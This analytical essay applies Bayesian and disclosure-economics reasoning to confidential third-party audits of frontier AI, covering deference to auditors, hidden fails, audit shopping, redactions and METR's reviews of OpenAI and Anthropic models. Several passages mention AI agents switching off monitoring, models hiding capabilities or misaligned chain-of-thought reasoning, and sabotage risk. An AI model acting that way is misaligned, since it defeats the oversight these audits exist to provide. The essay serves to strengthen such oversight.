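| Fail | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

If the auditor publishes only "pass" or "fail", and passes 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones as in the manager's original case, a pass raises her probability that the claim is true to 0.85. That is too low for a strong pass and too high for a marginal one.

The missing word can change her decision. If she knew the full grade, she would use the agent only after a strong pass, since a weak pass leaves her at 0.70, below her threshold. This is worth (0.42 × 10) − (0.015 × 30) = 3.75 units on average, compared with 3.05 if she must treat all passes alike. The auditor could give her the extra 0.70 units by publishing that one word, without releasing any confidential evidence.

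A claim that barely passes an audit has met the auditor's threshold, but it may not meet the reader's. An auditor that passes any claim it finds at least 60% likely is using a threshold that suits readers with less to lose than a hospital if the claim is false.

### Auditors who doubt themselves

A careful auditor may admit that its judgement could be wrong. This is welcome, but it creates a technical problem for the rule that outsiders should adopt an expert's opinions. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its opinions are the ones to defer to.

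An outsider can't always adopt all the opinions of whichever of two auditors is better informed. Suppose auditor A is only 80% sure that it is the better informed of the two. If the outsider assumes that A is better informed, then under that assumption he must be certain that A is better informed. But adopting all of A's opinions would require him to be only 80% sure of it.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. In their example, there are two possibilities, and the expert always gives a probability of 0.8 to the false one. If the expert learned that its own opinions were the expert ones, it could work out which possibility was true, so someone who considers the two equally likely can satisfy the repaired rule. Yet that person knows that the expert would lose every bet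 on the question if it acted on its actual opinions.

They propose a test based on decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever the decision, you would prefer to make it with the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a principle they call *Total Trust*. For any uncertain quantity X and any number t:

your expected value of X, given that the expert's is at least t, is at least t

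The probability of a claim is a special case, in which X equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Learning that the expert is at least 80% confident should then make you at least 80% confident.

A modest expert can pass this test. Suppose there are two possibilities, and the expert gives the first a probability of 0.9 when it is true and the second 0.8 when it is true. Someone who began at 50–50 should prefer the expert's probabilities to his own, since they are closer to the truth in both cases. But he should not simply copy them. If he learned that the expert gave 0.9 to the first possibility, he could infer that it was true, since the expert would otherwise have given it 0.2, and he would become more confident than the expert.

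A statement that the auditor is at least 80% confident is therefore more useful to the manager than a pass. If she trusts the auditor on this question in the way the test requires, the statement raises her confidence above her threshold of 0.75, even if the auditor also admits to some doubts. She applies the auditor's probability to her own gains and losses and does not need the auditor's opinion on whether a hospital should take the risk.

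An outsider's trust can also be limited to certain questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. An auditor may deserve trust on whether the developer ran its tests properly and much less on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The theory assumes, however, that the probability an expert reports is the one the expert believes. Outsiders who read a redacted report have to ask whether the auditor would have given the same figure privately.

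### When readers can see the evidence

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay from December 2007, Yudkowsky explained why an expert's opinion matters less once its basis is known. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Someone who already knows and understands the whole argument learns almost nothing more from the expert's belief:

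P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

The argument then *screens off* the expert's belief. In Yudkowsky's example, a pavement is slippery only when a sprinkler is running, and the sprinkler sometimes runs at night. Learning that it is night is therefore some evidence that the pavement is slippery, but the time of day is irrelevant to someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on.

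Suppose an auditor bases its verdict only on the developer's confidential logs. The logs look clean for 90% of sound monitoring systems and 20% of unsound ones. The auditor passes 95% of clean logs and, through carelessness, 10% of bad ones. If the manager sees only a pass, her credence that the system is sound rises from 0.70 to 0.88. If she sees for herself that the logs are clean, it rises to 0.91, and a pass then gives her no further evidence.

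The small difference between 0.88 and 0.91 is an average over very different cases. About one pass in 22 comes from bad logs. In those cases, a manager who could read the logs would lower their confidence to 0.23, while one who saw only the verdict would raise it to 0.88. Publishing the logs would expose the auditor's careless passes, which no statement about its general reliability can do.

When the logs are confidential, how much outsiders should trust a pass depends partly on who paid the auditor and whether it has made mistakes before. These questions would be a distraction if the evidence were public, since readers could judge the argument directly. A developer that withholds the evidence therefore can't reasonably object when critics examine the auditor instead of the argument.

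Yudkowsky adds that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because experts are more likely to know of counterevidence and a judgement may depend on decades of experience that readers lack. His argument also assumes that readers can follow the technical case. Most hospital managers could learn little from raw monitoring logs, so even full publication would help them mainly by letting other experts read the logs and raise objections.

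Unlike outsiders, auditors still have the evidence after they reach a verdict. Weatherson (2009) argues in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* that a person's own judgement does not screen off the evidence she based it on. Screening would explain why she shouldn't count her evidence and her judgement as separate support for her conclusion. But if her judgement replaced her evidence, she would then make a new judgement based on the first, which would replace the first in turn, and she would never be left with any evidence.

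Weatherson's argument matters when auditors disagree. Suppose two equally reliable auditors examine the same logs, and one passes the developer while the other fails it. On his view, each auditor can return to the logs, which may still favour one side after the two judgements cancel out. Outsiders have only the two judgements, so they may have to stay near their priors even if the confidential evidence clearly settles the question.

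### Is evidence of evidence always evidence?

An outsider might defend relying on a pass by citing the philosopher Richard Feldman's slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence". A pass suggests that the auditor has seen evidence for the claim, which seems to be a reason to believe it. Branden Fitelson replied in 2012 with counterexamples to the principle.

News can make it more likely that someone has seen conclusive evidence for a claim without making the claim itself more likely. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack and looks at it, and you learn only that it is black. This doubles the probability that he saw the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, and seeing that card would prove that he drew an ace. But the probability that he drew an ace is still 1/13, because the news also made the black cards that are not aces more likely.

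News about an auditor's access can work the same way. If the manager learns that an auditor spent three months inside the developer and interviewed its engineers, she should think the auditor is more likely to have strong evidence that the monitoring works, and also more likely to have strong evidence that it doesn't. Before the verdict, this news alone gives her no reason to become more confident in the developer, but it makes the verdict more informative.

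Knowing that some favourable evidence exists also isn't enough, because nearly every developer can produce at least one successful test of its monitoring, whether or not the monitoring is sound. If a developer presents only one weak test when it had every reason to present stronger ones, readers may even become less confident in its monitoring.

A more careful version of Feldman's idea still holds. Suppose the manager learns that the auditor's total evidence makes the claim at least 90% likely. If the auditor knows everything the manager knows, and reasons well from a starting point they share, the manager should be at least 90% confident too. An audit report therefore supports the claim more strongly when it states that the auditor weighed the unfavourable findings than when it only lists favourable ones. Even when these demanding conditions aren't met, a pass is evidence for the claim,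 provided the auditor was more likely to publish it if the claim was true than if it was false.

### Counting one dossier twice

When several auditors give verdicts, the most common mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose two auditors each pass 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a pass from either has a likelihood ratio of 4. If an outsider starts with even odds and the auditors' errors are independent, two passes multiply her odds by 16 and raise her credence from 0.50 to 0.94.

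Now suppose that both auditors rely on one dossier from the developer and have the same blind spots, so that whenever the dossier misleads one, it misleads the other. Once the first auditor passes the claim, the outsider can be certain that the second will too, so the second pass gives her no new evidence. The odds remain 4 to 1, and her credence should be 0.80. At 0.94, she would put the chance that the claim is false at about 6%, when it is really 20%.

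Most cases fall between these two. Suppose the second auditor is equally likely to copy the first one's answer or to work independently. Then 72% of true claims and 12% of false ones pass both audits, so two passes have a combined likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the outsider's probability that the claim is true to 0.86. This gain from the second audit is less than half of what a fully independent one would give.

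Outsiders can also count evidence twice when there is only one auditor. Suppose the manager began at 0.50 and moved to 0.70 because of test results that the developer published. If the auditor gave a pass only because it read the same results and found them convincing, the manager has already used most of the evidence behind the pass. She should stay close to 0.70, but applying the full likelihood ratio of 2.4 would take her to 0.85. News coverage can lead to more double counting, since ten articles about one audit all report the same verdict.

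A report on the audit can prevent much of the double counting of evidence if it identifies sources as well as conclusions. Readers need to know whether the auditor ran its own tests and which of the developer's documents earlier reviewers had also used. A developer can usually disclose that two reviewers read the same file without revealing its contents.

### What a layperson can still check

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers how a layperson who can't judge the subject herself can choose between rival experts. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the rivals' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the rivals' expertise, the rivals' interests and biases, and their past records. Confidentiality affects each kind differently.

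Confidentiality weakens experts' arguments more than the other evidence an outsider can use to judge an auditor. Goldman thought that even a layperson who cannot follow a technical debate might learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. But a critic who has not seen the confidential evidence can seldom object to the auditor's reading of it, so the absence of good objections is only weak evidence that the auditor is right. Outsiders learn more when two parties who have seen the evidence disagree in public, as METR and Anthropic did over the company's early warning threshold.

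Agreement among experts remains useful if they had separate access to the evidence. Goldman stressed that the number of people who agree is weak evidence by itself. If a hundred followers would believe a guru whether he was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own claim. An open letter from fifty researchers who trust an auditor but have not seen its files is mainly evidence about the auditor's reputation.

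An auditor's reputation belongs to Goldman's third category, which includes credentials. Outsiders can check an auditor's qualifications without seeing any confidential evidence, but these help less in a field with no standard for a rigorous audit. Another expert could provide a stronger appraisal by reading the confidential file and publishing an opinion on how well the auditor had used it.

Interests and biases are the easiest of the five to check. Outsiders can ask who paid for the audit, who chose the auditor, whether the auditor depends on the developer for future access, and who could change the report's text. The answers help outsiders judge which way the auditor is likely to err, but they are a poor guide to competence, since an auditor with no conflicts of interest can still miss a broken monitoring system.

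An expert's past record can reveal both bias and incompetence. Goldman argues that a layperson can check some of this record, even if she couldn't judge the claims when the expert made them, because some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can calculate that there will be an eclipse at a certain place on a certain date, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens.

Outsiders can check some audit conclusions against later events, as they can with eclipse predictions. If an auditor concludes that a developer will detect any serious security breach within a day, a later breach that goes unnoticed for a month shows that the conclusion was wrong. The claim about the manager's monitoring system is harder to check, because it might be false for years without any agent trying to switch the monitoring off. An auditor could add dated predictions to its verdict, such as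 how many monitoring failures the developer will report in the next six months. Outsiders could check these predictions without seeing the evidence behind them.

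## What if an unfavourable verdict could have been withheld?

The manager's calculations so far assume that she would have seen the auditor's verdict even if it had been unfavourable. Contracts do not always guarantee this. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it chose not to. Some terms, including METR's, have allowed a *silent exit*, in which the developer leaves an audit before publication and nobody tells the public.

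A developer's right to withhold verdicts can mislead outsiders in several ways that call for different corrections. The developer may hide a failing verdict (*suppression*). It may commission more audits until it passes one (*shopping*). Or the auditor may become more lenient because it knows the developer could walk away (*softening*).

### Hiding the fails

Suppose the developer publishes every pass and hides every fail. Hiding fails doesn't change how often the audit produces a pass, so the manager will still see one in 95% of cases where the claim is true and 40% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is still about 2.4, and a pass still raises her credence from 0.70 to 0.85, although people often feel that a pass should count for less if a fail would have stayed secret.

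Suppression instead changes what she should think when she sees nothing. If she knows that an audit took place and has finished, silence means a fail, and her credence should drop to 0.16. If she thinks there was only an even chance of an audit, she should expect to see nothing in 52.5% of cases where the claim is true and 80% where it is false, so silence should lower her credence only to 0.60. The table gives other values, assuming that whether an audit took place is independent of whether the monitoring works.

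| Chance that an audit took place | Credence after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.16 |

A developer that wants to hide a failing verdict therefore gains most by keeping the audit itself secret. Announcing the audit in advance removes most of this protection, although readers may need time to tell a withheld verdict from a late one.

The manager loses nothing from suppression, because she will not use the agent unless she sees a pass. Suppression harms people who will go ahead unless someone warns them. For example, a clinic that already uses the agent might gain 10 units if the monitoring works and lose 10 if it doesn't. Its credence that the monitoring works also starts at 0.70, and it will stop only if that falls below 0.50. If there is an even chance of an audit and the developer publishes every verdict, the clinic can stop after a fail, so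 the possible audit is worth about 0.7 units to it on average. If the developer hides fails, hearing no verdict lowers the clinic's credence only to 0.60, so it carries on whatever happens and the audit is worth nothing to it.

Suppression also makes it harder to judge the auditor. If the sceptic who suspected that his auditor passed everyone had known of one earlier fail, his confidence after a pass would have been 0.89 instead of 0.44. Hiding that fail protects the developer that received it but harms every sound developer the auditor later passes.

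### Commissioning audits until one passes

Suppose the developer commissions three audits and publishes a pass if any auditor gives one. Each auditor has the same error rates as before, and their errors are independent. A true claim will almost always receive at least one pass, while a false claim will receive at least one with probability 1 − 0.60³, or 0.78. A published pass therefore raises the manager's credence only from 0.70 to 0.748, just below the level at which she would use the agent. With ten audits, a published pass would leave her credence almost unchanged.

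About one in seven of these published passes would be accompanied by two withheld fails. A manager who saw all three verdicts in such a case would put the probability that the claim is true at 0.04. If she saw three passes, she would put it at 0.97. Usually she won't know how many audits there were. If she thinks the developer is equally likely to have commissioned one or three, she should put the probability at 0.79 after seeing a published pass.

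Shared blind spots made a second pass less valuable when outsiders could see every verdict, but here they help preserve the value of a pass by making it less useful for the developer to shop among auditors. If all three auditors would always reach the same verdict, the developer gains nothing by asking the other two, and a pass is still worth 0.85.

*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which companies that issue assets can see several credit ratings and disclose only the most favourable one before they auction the assets. Issuers have little reason to shop for ratings when the assets are simple, because the agencies' ratings are similar, but they benefit from shopping when the assets are complex enough for the ratings to differ. Frontier AI probably resembles the complex assets, since there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit and competent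 auditors can honestly disagree.

A developer can also select favourable conditions within a single audit. It might privately try several test settings, then invite the auditor to examine the one in which the monitoring does best. The auditor may not know about the others.

### Softening the auditor

A right to withdraw can affect the verdict even if the developer never uses it. An auditor that wants to publish its work and keep its access may settle close calls in the developer's favour. Without writing anything false, it might accept the developer's explanation for a worrying log, or narrow a claim until it can honestly pass it. Readers can sometimes detect the narrowing by comparing the claim that passed with the one the auditor set out to examine.

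Suppose the pressure raises the false-pass rate from 0.40 to 0.70 and leaves the pass rate for true claims at 0.95. A pass then raises the manager's credence to 0.76. The next table compares the three kinds of conduct, assuming she knows which one she faces and always knows an audit took place.

| What the developer does | False claims that get a published pass | Credence after a pass | Value of the audit to the manager |
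|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes one verdict, whatever it is | 40% | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| Hides fails | 40% | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| Commissions three audits and publishes any pass | 78% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Softens the auditor | 70% | 0.76 | 0.35 |

A developer can combine these methods. If it shops among three auditors that are all this lenient, a pass leaves the manager at 0.71.

Softening is the hardest of the three to detect from outside. A public list of audits would reveal hidden fails and repeated attempts, but if auditors always soften their verdicts when a developer threatens to withdraw, there are no withdrawals to list. An auditor can truthfully report that no developer has ever blocked its work, but this may be because it has never written anything a developer would want to block.

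### Why silence does not give everyone away

In theory, developers should find it hard to hide bad results, because customers will assume the worst about any developer that doesn't publish its results. Suppose every developer has an audit score from 0 to 100, all equally common. A developer can publish its score or hide it but can't falsify it, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect.

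If nobody published, customers would expect a score of 50, so every developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that developers who don't publish average 25, so those with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, repeats at 12.5 and at every lower average, until only developers with the lowest possible score have nothing to gain by publishing.

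The usual sources for the argument are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both are about sellers who must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavourable.

If AI audits worked like this, nobody would need to require developers to publish them. But the argument rests on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that customers know the score exists, that publishing is free, and that customers are suspicious enough when a score is withheld.

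Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. The better known of his two theories depends on outsiders being unsure whether the manager has any information. In the scoring example, suppose half of the developers have never had an audit and customers can't tell which. A silent developer might be an unaudited one, with an expected score of 50, so silence looks less bad. Unravelling stops at a score of about 41. Developers that score less hide their results, and customers treat every silent developer as a 41, which is the true average of the unaudited developers and the hidden low scores. If only 10% of developers were unaudited, unravelling would continue down to about 24. The manager's table showed the same pattern, with silence becoming worse news as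 an audit became more likely.

The unravelling can also stop if publishing harms the developer. Suppose every developer has a score, but publishing the report would reveal trade secrets worth 20 points to the developer. Only developers scoring above 40 will publish, and the silent ones will average 20. A customer can't tell whether a silent developer has a disastrous score or a middling one that didn't justify revealing its trade secrets.

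*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a market in which investors have some private information of their own. The manager still discloses only sufficiently good news, whether because disclosure is costly or because investors are unsure that he knows anything. Public information from other sources can lead managers to disclose more, contrary to the usual intuition that it would make their own disclosures unnecessary. If the same holds for AI, good reporting on a developer might lead it to release more audit results.

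### Are people suspicious enough?

The last assumption is about psychology, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment that tested it. Participants played a simple game in which a sender has private information and decides whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acts. The researchers also asked the players what they believed about each other, to tell mistaken beliefs apart from careless choices.

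The senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

The senders were right to expect leniency from receivers, so withholding was not a mistake. In the scoring example, if customers treat silence as a score of 30, every developer with less than 30 will hide its score, and the hidden scores will average 15. If customers treat silence as 20, the hidden scores will average 10. Any score above zero that customers assign to silence will be twice the average hidden score, and they can only discover this if they eventually see the hidden scores.

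Readers of AI audits seldom get that feedback, because a failing verdict that a developer hides usually stays hidden. They are more like the receivers who did badly than those who learned from experience. A laboratory game is a limited guide to how insurers or regulators would behave, because they have more at stake and can ask a developer directly whether it has had an audit. Members of the public have less chance to ask and may not know there is anything to ask about.

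### Is a redaction bad news?

Readers of a redacted report know that something is missing, but they have to work out why, and that depends on the developer's rule for withholding information. Suppose the report has a passage on how often the monitoring failed in internal tests. Before reading the report, the manager thinks the developer would withhold this passage in 90% of cases where the monitoring is unsound and 60% of cases where it is sound.

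If the passage is missing, her credence should fall from 0.70 to 0.61. If it is there, the developer's willingness to publish it should raise her credence to 0.90, even before she considers the details. The fall is smaller than the rise because she gave the passage a 69% chance of being missing. In an industry where nearly everyone redacts, an unusually open report is strong evidence against trouble, and a redaction is only weak evidence of it.

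If the developer's rule for withholding results does not depend on what the tests found, the decision to publish or withhold a result should not change her mind. A developer might withhold all internal failure rates as a matter of policy, for instance. But she needs some reason to believe that it applies the policy to good results as well as bad ones. She would have one if the developer had withheld a result from an earlier report and that result later proved favourable.

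These figures describe the effect of a redaction before the manager has heard any verdict. If a pass has already raised her confidence to 0.85, treating the redaction as separate evidence would lower it to 0.79. That is probably too low if the auditor read the redacted passage before passing the claim, because the verdict already reflects part of what the passage contained. That reason does not apply if the auditor saw only the redacted text.

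A redaction can be informative even if the developer removes only details that would help attackers. Reports on more capable models usually contain more of these details, so a redaction suggests that the model is more capable. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is highly capable, and that the developer redacts 90% of reports on highly capable models and 50% of reports on others. A redaction then raises her credence that the model is highly capable from 0.50 to 0.64. If monitoring works for 60% of highly capable models and 80% of others, her credence that it works for this model falls from 0.70 to 0.67.

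The effect is much larger when the claim is about what the model can do. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, but redacts the model's answers because they are hazardous, the redaction is direct evidence against the claim. The developer would have little reason to redact answers as hazardous if the model had given no dangerous ones.

For the same reason, if a developer redacts more from one report to the next, that doesn't necessarily mean it has become more evasive, since its models may have become more dangerous to describe. Comparing reports on models of similar capability would help readers separate the two explanations. An auditor who has read the missing text can help more by stating whether it affected the conclusions, so readers don't have to guess the developer's rule for redacting.

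### Steering belief by choosing the test

A developer that publishes every result can still influence what readers believe, because it can choose which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

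With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, since any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Of 1,000 defendants, that would be all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. Half of the 600 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, assuming she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

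The judge updates her beliefs correctly. Her credence in guilt is 0.5 after an incriminating result and 0 after an exonerating one, and the average is (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.30, which equals her prior, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other limit on the prosecutor, so he chooses the spread of beliefs that raises her credence just enough to convict as many defendants as possible. She reaches the right decision for 700 of the 1,000 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

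The manager is in a similar position. She starts with a 0.70 probability that the monitoring system is sound, and will use the agent if that reaches 0.75. The best test for the developer would pass every sound system and seven-ninths of the unsound ones. A pass would raise her probability to exactly 0.75, and a fail would lower it to 0. She would see a pass 93% of the time, so her average probability after the test would still be 0.70 (0.933 × 0.75 + 0.067 × 0). The developer's chance of a sale would rise from zero to 93%, compared with 70% under a perfect test. The manager would gain nothing on average, because the benefit of using sound systems would exactly cancel the harm from unsound ones.

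A real developer couldn't tune a test so precisely, but it could make the test easier to pass without lying. For example, it could ask the auditor to try only crude ways of switching off the monitoring, which any sound system would catch and most unsound ones would too. Control over scope is therefore valuable even to a developer that has promised to publish everything, and it has already caused a dispute involving the evaluator Apollo Research.

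Steering works here because the manager's choice changes suddenly at a credence of 0.75. If she instead paid in proportion to her credence, every test would give the developer the same income on average. For the general case, Kamenica and Gentzkow graph the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. By choosing a test, the sender can reach any point on a straight line between two points on the graph, so a test helps whenever such a line passes above the graph at the prior. For the manager, the line runs from no sale at a credence of 0 to a certain sale at 0.75, and at her prior of 0.70 it gives a 0.93 chance of a sale.

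A developer gains nothing from an informative audit if its customers already intend to buy. The clinic, for example, will keep using the agent unless its credence falls below 0.50, so an audit can only lose the developer a customer. Voluntary audits therefore appeal most to developers whose customers are undecided, and these are also the customers a developer has most reason to influence.

The manager could protect herself by committing in advance to require a credence of 0.90, if she could make that commitment binding. The developer's best test would then pass only about 26% of unsound systems, and she would gain about 4.7 units on average instead of nothing. The rule would be hard to keep, because after a pass that raised her credence to 0.80 she would be better off using the agent anyway. A hospital might keep to it by adopting a fixed purchasing policy.

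### When readers do not know which test was run

The judge in the example knows exactly which investigation the prosecutor chose and can rely on him to report the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases that come close to this. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. An AI developer usually faces no such requirements, and outsiders rarely see the contract that sets the audit's scope.

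A right to hide results would not help the prosecutor as long as the judge knew which investigation the prosecutor had run. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the possible outcomes are the same if the prosecutor sees the result privately and chooses how much to reveal, provided that whatever he reveals is verifiable. The judge can treat any gap in the report as bad news, as buyers do in Milgrom's model. They also prove that the prosecutor could not gain more under any other rules of communication. A perfectly rational reader who knows the test is therefore no easier to mislead when the developer can withhold the result. Real readers may be easier to mislead, because they often don't know the test and, as Jin and colleagues found, tend to trust silence too much.

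Outsiders can learn less than they might hope from how often audits succeed. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. That conviction rate is compatible with very different shares of guilty defendants. If a zealous colleague designed every earlier investigation to maximise convictions, half of the convicted defendants and none of the acquitted ones were guilty, so only 20% were guilty overall. At the other extreme, all of the convicted defendants and nearly half of the acquitted ones might have been guilty, for a total close to 70%.

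The manager would face the same problem if she learned only that hospitals like hers, which use an agent at 0.75 or above, had gone ahead after 80% of audits. Anywhere from 60% to 95% of the audited systems could have been sound, depending on who designed the tests and how they did it.

### When the auditor decides how much to reveal

Auditors may also have reasons to tell the public little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn the quality of a seller's product and then choose what to reveal to buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

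The scoring example shows why such a certificate can be so profitable. Suppose a single certifier gives its certificate to every developer that pays, except those with a score of 0. Certified developers then have an average score of about 50, while customers assume that anyone without a certificate scored 0. Each developer will pay almost the whole value of 50 points to avoid that assumption, even though the certificate excludes hardly anyone.

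According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that award pass/fail labels to consumer products also typically keep the exact test results confidential. One example is Underwriters Laboratory, which tests product safety. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives the expected energy use and its cost. Both labels are based on ordinary measurements that involve few secrets, so confidentiality alone does not explain why some verdicts give so little detail.

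Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, having several rating agencies instead lets issuers shop for a favourable rating, because issuers see the ratings first and show buyers only the best one. More auditors could make AI verdicts more informative if developers had to publish every auditor's verdict, but if developers can discard the verdicts they dislike, each additional auditor gives an unsound system another chance to pass.

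## What have published reviews of frontier AI said about the evidence they left out?

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it needed some facts that only OpenAI knew. A test can understate a model's ability if the developer trained the model to hide it, or has better tools for drawing it out than the testers do. METR therefore sent OpenAI an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or correct. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the two ways it examined, automating AI research and operating independently of humans.

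Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had removed from the public report: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text, because METR had not intended the report as robust formal oversight.

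The checklist is the most important item on Sato's list, because METR's conclusion partly depended on it. METR showed readers more of the next checklist in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and again found the risk low. It published a table that paired each of its five main assumptions with a summary of what OpenAI had asserted. For example, METR assumed that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI, and OpenAI asserted that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions. For one assumption, the table records only that OpenAI had shared confidential information. Readers could see which parts of METR's conclusion would fail if a particular assertion was false, but METR had not independently verified any of the assertions, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

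### A wrong answer from a cooperative developer

An assurance can be wrong even when the developer is trying to help, as Anthropic's first report on *sabotage risk* showed in October 2025. The term meant the risk that an AI system's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed.

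METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually broad access to documents. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic also completed a checklist of ten assumptions. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

One assumption was that training had not discouraged the model from revealing misaligned thoughts in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training had done so, the absence of such thoughts would be weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR said at the time that its questions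 had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications.

Anthropic made this mistake while answering an auditor's direct question, apparently without intending to deceive. METR asked for more detail in five areas, and in one of them the original answer was wrong. The error rate among the other answers is probably lower than one in five, since an auditor tends to press where it has doubts. But for the answers METR did not press, readers are relying only on the developer's care. Three weeks later, METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended partly on OpenAI's unverified assertion that it had put no direct training pressure on that model to hide misaligned reasoning.

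METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs did not substantially conflict with the company's answers. One interview could have revealed a careless answer that most employees knew was wrong, but it was unlikely to reveal something that only a few people knew.

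When METR published the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that it did not expect its methods to withstand a developer trying to game the process. The verdict is therefore much better evidence against honest mistakes by Anthropic than against concealment.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. The informal understanding was that the company would look only for leaks of confidential information, and it made no changes. Anthropic influenced the review more through ordinary discussion. Between an earlier version and the published one, the number of significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and the number of minor ones from 17 to 9. Many of the issues were dropped because Anthropic improved its report or answered METR's objections, but outsiders cannot check the answers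 it gave privately.

### Four criteria for judging a redaction

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by the same four criteria it had used in the pilot. This time Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version.

| Criterion | What METR considers | Finding for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
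| Scope | How much the developer removed, and of what kind | Five passages, each with a footnote to mark the gap |
| Justification | Whether the reasons the developer gives in public are the right ones | Broadly yes, with two labels that METR would have worded differently |
| Balancing test | Whether the redactions fairly balance the developer's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing | Yes, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
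| Materiality | Whether the missing text matters to METR's disagreements with the developer | No large influence on METR's conclusions |

The scope criterion covers both the location and the size of the gaps. In the pilot, METR valued that Anthropic marked every deletion where it occurred, because readers could then be confident that the rest of the text was complete.

Under the justification criterion, METR corrected two of the reasons Anthropic gave for its five deletions. Anthropic had attributed four deletions to protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. These corrections are small, but no outsider could have made them, and they partly address the problem that outsiders cannot tell a commercial reason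 for secrecy from a safety reason.

The balancing test is the most subjective of the four. METR believed that publishing the five passages would have had drawbacks for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. A competitor, a regulator and a hospital might each weigh these effects differently, and none of them can see what METR was weighing.

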